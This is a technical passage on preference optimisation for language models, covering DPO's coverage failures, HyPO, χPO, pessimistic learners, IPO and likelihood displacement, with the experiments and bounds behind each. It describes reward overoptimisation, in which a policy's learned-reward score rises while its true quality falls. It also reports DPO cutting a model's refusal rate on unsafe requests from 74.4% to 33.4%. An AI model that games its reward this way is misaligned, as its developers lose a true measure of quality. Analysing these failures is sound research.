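There is some evidence that probability does leave the training pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually fell during training, so other responses must have gained probability. The measurement doesn't show whether those responses were worse, and the two responses in a pair are only a tiny part of what a language model can write. *Rethinking DPO* attributes the fall partly to the form of the loss, so limited coverage may not be the only cause.

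DPO can also fail to learn an excellent response because the comparisons leave it out. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss contains no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of such a response. So although the starting point and the gradients may keep DPO away from the worst policies that fit its data, they don't lead it to the best one.

Gopalan and colleagues add that good coverage isn't enough either. They construct a case with a uniform reference policy, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the number of responses. DPO still lowers the expected reward because the policy class can't represent the true reward. This is consistent with the bound for DPO, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data, because that assumption can't hold in their case.

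### HyPO: adding the online KL term to DPO

Song and colleagues also propose a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing KL term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

In theory, the extra term enforces the limit of $2R'/\beta$ on the KL divergence, but $R'$ is unknown in practice, so the developer chooses $\lambda$ by hand. At each step the training code computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored records. It also samples two new responses to each prompt from the current policy and uses their log-ratios as a penalty in the reward for an RLOO update. Putting the log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. The new responses need no labels, and there is no reward model or critic to train.

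The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and two small open models from the Pythia family. DPO and HyPO both trained for one pass over about 93,000 preference records with $\beta=0.05$, and HyPO used $\lambda=0.0001$. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments on 600 posts. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | DPO, Pythia 1.4B | HyPO, Pythia 1.4B | DPO, Pythia 2.8B | HyPO, Pythia 2.8B |
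|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 42.17% (2.5) | 46.44% (2.39) | 44.39% (0.4) | 50.50% (1.89) |
| Reward-model score | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.37 (0.05) | 2.43 (0.10) | 2.51 (0.13) |
| KL from reference | 44.90 (1.29) | 27.07 (2.34) | 68.95 (3.08) | 48.98 (4.23) |

The fall in KL divergence is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is fairly clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three runs. With the reward model's score as the reward and $\beta=0.05$, HyPO improves the objective $J$ by about 1.1 for both models. At least four-fifths of that improvement comes from the lower KL penalty.

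These results don't show that keeping within the theorem's KL limit helped. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model's summaries, the reward model's average score was about 2.5, so $R'$ must be at least 2.5 and the limit, $2R'/\beta$, at least 100. Plain DPO's KL divergence was 69, already within that limit, so HyPO applied a stronger penalty than the theory called for. A larger $\beta$ might also have reduced DPO's KL divergence, but Song and colleagues report the comparison at only one value of $\beta$.

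In a longer run of five passes over the data, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO did. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only its last four layers trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Average scores on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks differed by less than half a point.

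The chat results are hard to attribute to the KL term, because HyPO also penalised long responses in this experiment. HyPO keeps DPO's advantage in memory but loses much of its advantage in speed, since generating text takes much longer than scoring stored responses. One pass took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO on the same eight GPUs.

No published work appears to repeat HyPO on newer models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results on Llama-3-8B-Base for a method with the same name, but that method changes how the DPO loss uses the reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers, including Song and colleagues, often infer that online methods are superior from comparisons with DPO and closely related losses, though a different offline loss might do better.

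The nearest later test is by Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on HyPO. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR, using DPO in both the offline and online arms. For the online arm, they fitted a reward model to the original preference data, sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same hyperparameters and no new human labels.

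Swamy and colleagues conclude that weak regularisation can't explain the whole gap between online and offline training. They note that adding a KL term to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't fully close the gap, and that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. They also argue that their online and offline arms used the same regulariser, but this argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO regularises the policy only through the responses in its training pairs, and the online arm had different pairs.

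## Why a KL penalty does not make up for missing data

A KL penalty only weakly keeps a policy where its reward estimates are reliable. It holds the policy near its reference, which is usually the source of the data. But the damage from a reward error grows with the ratio between new and old probabilities, while KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

### A small divergence with a huge ratio

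Suppose the reference gives a strange response a probability of $e^{-50}$, about $2\times10^{-22}$. Training raises this to 10% and shrinks all the other probabilities in proportion. The reverse KL divergence is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{e^{-50}}+0.9\,\ln 0.9\approx 4.77-0.09\approx 4.7$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a divergence of about 4.6 incurs a penalty of only 0.23 units of reward. That looks like a cautious update, since the summarisation policies in the HyPO experiments had divergences between 27 and 69. But the probability ratio is $0.1\,e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$.

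Suppose the reference policy gives a response probability $e^{-50}$. A dataset sampled from the reference would almost certainly not contain it. If all responses are equally good but the reward model scores this one 2.5 too high, the optimal KL-regularised policy with $\beta=0.05$ produces it about half the time, because the error contributes a factor of $e^{2.5/0.05}=e^{50}$, which cancels the reference's $e^{-50}$.

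A probability of $e^{-50}$ is common for a single exact string, because 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 give that value. The example is more worrying if "response" means a whole class of outputs that share one reward error, such as answers in the wrong language.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]-1$$

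In the example it is about $5\times10^{19}$. The average ratio, $C^\pi=1+\chi^2$, is a measure of how well the reference's data cover $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward error $e(y)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

An error of 2.5 on the strange response contributes only $3.5\times10^{-11}$ to the root mean square error on the data. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{C^\pi}$, about $7.2\times10^9$, gives 0.25, exactly the average error under a policy that writes the response 10% of the time. The multiplier is this large even though the KL divergence is only 4.7.

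### Overoptimisation

The practical symptom is overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this with a synthetic set-up in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. A 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with DPO and related losses, often before the end of the first pass over the data. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team found the same problem in larger models.

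Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the problem lies in the data or the algorithm. No offline method can help if the preference records contain too little information, but they argue that existing methods waste information the records do contain. A dataset that covers some good policy well should be enough to find a policy about as good, even if it covers most other policies badly. Such a guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, whereas an all-policy guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose.

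### A chi-squared version of DPO

Their method, χPO, optimises expected reward minus a penalty that combines the chi-squared and KL divergences. The derivation follows DPO's. For a penalty built from a convex function $f$ of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimal policy satisfies $r=\beta f'(z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, provided it gives every response some probability. For KL, this yields DPO's $\beta\ln z$. Chi-squared alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula breaks down. The KL term prevents that, and together they give the link function

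$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z$$

χPO replaces $\ln z$ with $\phi(z)$ in the DPO loss and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. Nothing else changes, so training needs the same stored records and the same two models.

Near $z=1$, $\phi$ has twice the slope of the logarithm, so χPO behaves like DPO with a doubled $\beta$. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, its optimum is about (0.379, 0.326, 0.295), close to the KL optimum for $\beta=2$. The two methods differ far from the reference. For the overrated strange response, solving $z+\ln z=51$ gives a ratio of about 47, so its probability rises from $2\times10^{-22}$ to only $9\times10^{-21}$, whereas under KL it rises to one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the largest ratio at the optimum is roughly $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Under KL it can be as large as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$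 and $\beta=0.05$, the two values are 21 and 485 million.

The guarantee concerns the expected true reward, $\bar r(\pi)$, with no penalty subtracted. For a comparison policy $\pi'$ and a suitable $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$\bar r(\pi')-\bar r(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the implicit reward differences. The only coverage term in the bound is that of $\pi'$. The reference has $C=1$, so the theorem also limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the reference.

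The main step of the proof is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square reward error on the data. The learned reward can overrate a policy by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and the penalty subtracts about $\beta C$. However large $C$ is,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

With the penalty $\beta C$, no policy can gain much by moving to responses that the data cover poorly. If a KL penalty replaces $\beta C$, the left-hand side has no comparable limit, because $C$ can be $5\times10^{19}$ when the KL divergence is 4.7.

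The theorem limits the implicit rewards to $V_{\max}$, so every policy in the class has a ratio of at most about $V_{\max}/\beta$. One could object that this is a form of all-policy coverage, and that the theorem therefore assumes its conclusion. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimum for their penalty already respects such a limit, so discarding policies that violate it does not exclude the optimum. The same filter would be useless for DPO, whose optimum can have an exponentially large ratio. This reply seems right, but the theorem still requires the class to contain the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi'}$, which is unknown, and choosing $\beta$ without it replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}$ in the bound with $C^{\pi'}$.

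The construction that Huang and colleagues use to separate the two methods has four responses to one prompt. The reference writes a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It writes an excellent response (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and otherwise writes a second bad response. Only two reward functions are possible, the true one and one that swaps the excellent response with the rare bad one. With $n=1{,}000$ pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Working out the policies in that case gives:

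| Policy | β | Decent response | Overrated response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DPO, best β | 0.145 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χPO | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=0.05$, DPO ends up far worse than the reference policy, and every response in the data becomes less likely. A better $\beta$ avoids most of this loss at this sample size. In theory, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for χPO, but only $1/\ln n$ for DPO, as the sample size $n$ grows. Several earlier papers proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO as a remedy, but Huang and colleagues show that this fails on a similar construction. The guarantees for that remedy require a convexity condition that neural networks don't meet.

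The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The figures are win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
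| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage is that it degrades less at bad settings. The doubled slope near the reference can't explain this, because DPO collapses at $\beta=0.005$ while χPO stays above 50%. But χPO also deteriorates over four passes at $\beta=0.05$, and after four passes it does better with the smaller $\beta$, which the theory doesn't predict. These results are good evidence that χPO is robust to overtraining, but they come from one small model on one task and are only weak evidence that it would improve a well-tuned run.

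### Explicit pessimism and its cost

χPO is an indirect form of pessimism. The direct form estimates how uncertain each reward is and subtracts that amount before choosing a policy. If the data contain numerical rewards and the learner treats each of $K$ prompt-response pairs separately, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* uses the penalty

$$b(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(2K/\delta)}{N(x,y)}}$$

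where $N(x,y)$ counts how often the pair appears. With $K=4$ and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.045 after 10,000 observations and 0.45 after 100. The learner then applies the usual formula, $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, to the lowered rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt would change nothing, so pessimism matters only where uncertainty differs between responses.

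Lowering the estimates makes the errors one-sided. With high probability, no response has an estimated reward above its true one, so the policy can't chase an overrated response. It can only neglect an underrated one, and that hurts only if the optimal policy uses it. For a single decision, the regret then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(r^*-\hat r)^2\big]$$

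The average is over the optimal policy's responses alone, which is why covering that one policy is enough.

The count-based penalty is easy to compute but useless for text, because almost no response appears twice. With linear features, the penalty is the length of the response's feature vector, weighted by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. For a neural network, the exact version requires finding, for each response, the two reward functions that differ least on the data and most on that response. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* points to heuristics that approximate this efficiently. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can implement such a penalty faithfully for a large language model. Both can be true, since a heuristic may work well even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026),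 in *Beyond Pessimism*, add that pessimistic methods need careful tuning. χPO avoids a separate uncertainty estimate by using a probability ratio that the training code already computes.

### What learning without pessimism requires

Unregularised learning typically has regret that falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as much data. KL regularisation allows $1/n$, because regret near the optimum grows with the square of the reward error. The theory up to late 2026 mostly concerns what a learner must assume, or pay, to reach this faster rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the reward class, the main bounds are:

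| Learner | Coverage the bound depends on | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fitted rewards directly | Every response, however rare | $D^2/(\beta n)$ |
| Uses fitted rewards directly | None beyond data from the reference | $e^{1/\beta}/(\beta n)$ |
| Pessimistic | Responses of the optimal policy | $D_*^2/(\beta n)$ |

When the learner treats each response to a single prompt separately, $D^2$ is one divided by the smallest reference probability, and $D_*^2$ is the average of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the optimal policy's responses.

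The second row comes from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). No candidate for the optimal policy can make a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so data from the reference policy cover every candidate up to that factor, and pessimism is unnecessary. This result is useful at $\beta=1$, where the factor is 2.7, but not at $\beta=0.05$, where it is 485 million.

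Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, find the same trade-off when an episode has $H$ steps, each with its own reward. Their method without pessimism reaches the fast rate, but with a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ that their pessimistic version removes. Text is an easier case because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* notes that the optimal policy's probability ratio is then at most $e^{H/\beta}$.

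Pessimism doesn't remove every exponential factor. For Bradley-Terry labels, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a $1/n$ bound for a pessimistic learner under single-policy coverage, with a factor of $e^B$ for rewards between 0 and $B$. The factor arises because near-unanimous labels carry little information about the size of a reward difference. It doesn't grow as $\beta$ shrinks, so at small $\beta$ it is far smaller than $e^{B/\beta}$. In the paper's setting, some labels are also flipped at random to protect the labellers' privacy. At a privacy parameter of 1, this affects about 27% of labels, and $n$ labels are worth about $0.21n$ unflipped ones.

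*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* bounds the regret of a pessimistic learner when the data contain numerical rewards. Let $C^*$ be the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The regret is about $KC^*/(\beta n)$ for large $\beta$ and $\sqrt{KC^*/n}$ for small $\beta$. The change occurs at $\beta\approx\sqrt{KC^*/n}$, which is about 0.028 for $K=4$, $C^*=2$ and $n=10{,}000$. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, so the factor $C^*$, which can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, is unavoidable. Pessimism therefore helps most when the data cover the optimal policy well but poorly cover some worse policy that looks good.

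The data requirements also depend on the divergence. For penalties built from a strongly convex $f$, which include chi-squared but not reverse KL, *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves a $1/n$ rate with neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the paper measures regret against the optimum of the same penalised objective, and a strong penalty makes that optimum conservative.

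Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is by contrast only 0.105 for the policy that gives a 10% probability to the response whose reference probability is $e^{-50}$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, still obtain a $1/n$ rate with pessimism, but their bound grows with the square of $C^*$. They also point out that forward KL stays finite when a policy leaves the reference's support, so the data may not identify the optimum. This matters for developers who put the GRPO estimate in the loss, because for single-token responses its gradient is that of forward KL.

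### A failure with good coverage

None of these upper bounds proves that a learner without pessimism must fail when the data cover the optimal policy well. Song and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that such a learner can fail. In November 2026, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* proved a failure of this kind for data with observed rewards.

The construction has one common response and many rare ones that are slightly worse. In a small version, suppose the reference policy produces the common response half the time and divides the other half equally among 1,000 rare responses. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The common response succeeds 75% of the time, and each rare response succeeds 50%. The learner receives 2,000 samples, so each rare response appears about once.

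About 24% of the rare responses will appear at least once and succeed every time they appear. Their estimated reward is 1, compared with about 0.75 for the common response. With $\beta=0.05$, a learner that uses these estimates uncorrected gives these responses 97% of the probability, although they are no better than the other rare ones. Its regret is about 0.31, compared with only 0.09 for the untrained reference policy.

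The optimal policy writes the common response 99.3% of the time, so no probability ratio exceeds 2. The data cover this policy very well, but not the policies that favour lucky responses. The all-policy coefficient $D^2$ is 2,000, while $D_*^2$ is about 15. A count-based penalty solves the problem because one success is too little evidence to outweigh a thousand observations of the common response. The pessimistic policy writes the common response almost every time and has a regret of about 0.0003.

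More generally, the theorem shows that when $\beta$ is below a threshold that shrinks roughly as $1/\ln n$, the learner without pessimism loses a constant fraction of the reward range on such instances. More data never help, because the number of rare responses grows with $n$. The pessimistic learner's loss goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The result doesn't settle the conjecture for preference labels, although the same mechanism looks plausible there, since a rare response could win its only comparison by chance. The result also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. A reward model with shared parameters might represent the rare responses similarly and average out the chance errors in their rewards, or it might spread the error from one lucky response to similar ones.

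Whether pessimism is needed at large $\beta$ is still open, and it can hurt performance when the data are good. The same paper found that in simulations where the data covered the optimal policy's path well, the learner without a penalty lost less than both pessimistic versions.

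## What happens with few labels per pair

Most preference datasets have one label for each pair. The label records which response won, but not how often it would win if other labellers judged the same pair. Maximum-likelihood fitting estimates that the winning response would always win, so the fitted reward difference grows without limit, and DPO's $\beta$ no longer determines how far the final policy moves from the reference.

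### One label and an infinite reward difference

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each, labellers prefer A 75% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of 75%. Suppose also that the dataset has only one label for this pair, and it favours A. If $u$ is A's implicit reward minus B's, the DPO loss on this label is $-\ln\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling towards zero as $u$ goes to infinity. Training therefore pushes B's probability towards zero.

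Changing $\beta$ doesn't help. Since $u$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of A over B, an infinite $u$ means infinite log-odds at any $\beta$, and $\beta$ only affects how fast the odds grow. The right odds are 3 to 1, but with one logit per response and a step size of 1, gradient descent at $\beta=1$ reaches about 2,000 to 1 after 1,000 steps and 2 million to 1 after a million. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds after 1,000 steps are about 4 trillion to 1.

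Extra labels on the pair help only if they don't all agree. With a true preference of 75% for A over B, two labels agree 62.5% of the time, four all agree 32% of the time, and ten all agree 5.6% of the time. Unanimous labels can also favour the worse response. A single label favours B a quarter of the time, and DPO's limit is then a policy that never writes A.

### When a finite estimate exists

In 1957, Lester Ford proved the classical condition for a finite Bradley-Terry estimate. The labels for one prompt form a graph, with an arrow from the loser to the winner of each label. If each response has its own reward, the estimate is finite if and only if this graph is strongly connected, which means that we can follow arrows from every response to every other. Equivalently, however we split the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If one group won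 every label between them, raising all its rewards by the same amount would make those labels more probable and leave the rest unchanged, so the likelihood would have no maximum.

Identification required only that comparisons connect the responses, because unlimited Bradley-Terry labels include wins in both directions on every compared pair. With one label per pair, comparisons can be connected without being strongly connected, as is always the case for a chain or a star. For the three answers to the sky question, one label on each of the three pairs gives a finite estimate only if the labels form a cycle, which happens 18% of the time. The three fitted rewards are then equal, so the fitted policy is the same as the reference. A single ranking without ties never gives a finite estimate by itself, because every label favours the higher-ranked response. This was true even when Ouyang and colleagues'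 labellers ranked nine responses and so supplied 36 labels.

Sharing parameters across prompts reduces the problem, because labels on other prompts can supply the disagreement that a pair with one label lacks. Suppose the reward is $w$ times one feature, and the winner's feature is higher than the loser's by 1 in three records and lower by 1 in a fourth. The best fit is $w=\ln 3$, although no pair has more than one label.

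The general obstacle is separation, which occurs when some setting of the parameters ranks every winner above its loser. With linear rewards, the loss then keeps falling as those parameters grow in proportion. Adding features makes separation easier, and separation is certain if the records' feature differences are linearly independent. A language model has billions of parameters and typically trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of records, so it can probably separate any dataset without contradictory labels on the same pair.

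### IPO and its finite margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the log-odds scale. They rewrite the objective that RLHF and DPO share as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data and $\Psi(p)=\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. On this scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. At 100%, the value is infinite and outweighs the KL penalty at any $\beta$. Their example is a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because there are only a few labels. With three labels, this happens 51% of the time.

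Their method, IPO, uses $\Psi(p)=p$ instead. A response's reward is then its average win rate against responses from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. The loss for one record is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

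The factor of one half comes from using each record twice, once in each order. The target for $h$ is $1/\beta$ when the winner is listed first and zero when the loser is listed first. The average of the two squared errors is the loss above plus a constant.

A single label now has a finite effect, though it can still be large when $\beta$ is small. In the example with equal reference probabilities, IPO with $\beta=1$ stops when the log-odds of A reach 0.5, so the policy writes A 62% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it stops when they reach 5, and the policy writes A 99.3% of the time.

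Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give a closed-form solution for policies whose logits are linear in features and whose reference is uniform. With equal weight on every record, it is the least-squares formula

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top\mathbf 1$$

where each row of $S$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. Doubling $\beta$ halves every parameter, so $\beta$ again controls the distance from the reference, even if the data are separated.

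IPO has a different target from DPO, though. If a share $p$ of unlimited labels favours A, the IPO loss is lowest at $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With $p=0.75$ and $\beta=1$, that is 0.25, and the policy produces A 56% of the time, instead of 75% under DPO. This is right for a developer who wants to maximise the win rate. For a developer who believes in a Bradley-Terry reward, IPO's estimate is stable, unlike DPO's, but it is an estimate of the wrong policy.

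IPO doesn't fill gaps in the comparison graph either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its solution is unique if the data distribution and the reference have the same support. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss controls only the ratio of two probabilities, so with too few comparisons the solution isn't unique and the KL regularisation fails. In the least-squares formula, the solution isn't unique when $S^\top S$ has no inverse.

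### Reward models, early stopping and bounded rewards

A reward model minimises the same logistic loss as DPO, so on separated data its fitted reward differences also grow without bound. If they became infinite, KL-regularised reinforcement learning would give the losing response zero probability, as DPO does in the same limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models avoid infinite rewards in practice because developers regularise them, which leaves them underfitted. The finite rewards then keep the policy close to the reference. DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats in presenting IPO. The protection they describe depends on how developers train the reward model, so training one to convergence on separated data would remove it too.

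When the reward is bounded, $\beta$ again limits how far the policy can move from the reference. Under Song and colleagues' limit of $R'$ on the size of the scores, a unanimous pair can multiply the winner's odds by at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, although this is still enormous when $\beta$ is small. Rescaling the scores to unit variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did, has a similar effect. For example, two equally likely responses get scores of 1 and −1 however far apart their fitted rewards were, so the size of the difference comes from the rescaling and not from the labels.

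Early stopping limits how far training moves towards the infinite estimate. In a single pass over the data, each record contributes to only one update. But the final policy then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$, so two runs with the same $\beta$ can end at very different distances from the reference. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, DPO's win rate fell as the number of passes increased, which fits this account, although poor coverage could also have contributed.

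Another option is to replace the hard label with a probability, as the Ministral 3 team did with its reward model's estimates. With a target of 75%, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of $\ln 3$. How well this works depends on how accurately the reward model estimates the probabilities, which it also has to learn from a limited number of labels.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference gives the winner, the loser and a third response probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The policies (0.8, 0.08, 0.12) and (0.2, 0.02, 0.78) both make the winner ten times as likely as the loser, so they have the same DPO loss. The second policy halves the winner's probability and moves most of the probability to the third response, which does not appear in any labelled pair.

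Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

If each response has its own logit, a gradient step on one record always makes the winner more likely, but this is not guaranteed when responses share parameters. A language model computes a vector from the text so far, the hidden embedding, and takes its dot product with each token's unembedding vector to get that token's logit. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the winner's unembedding minus the loser's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

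Suppose unembeddings had a single dimension running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which is the affirmative direction, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" also makes "Yes" more likely. If the starting probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, moving the hidden embedding two units in this direction changes them to about 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. This raises the odds of "No" over "Never" about sevenfold, consistent with the label, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

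Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
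|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

The last row has the largest fall but is harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes". The harmful cases are those in which the two answers had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues report similar findings with IPO. Its finite margin doesn't help, because its loss also depends only on a difference.

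A larger experiment trained models to refuse unsafe requests. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that similar pairs cause the most displacement, and it measures similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

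$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the winner and the loser. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the training loss. The theorem's derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, which is a considerable simplification, so the filtering results are better evidence for the score than the theorem is.

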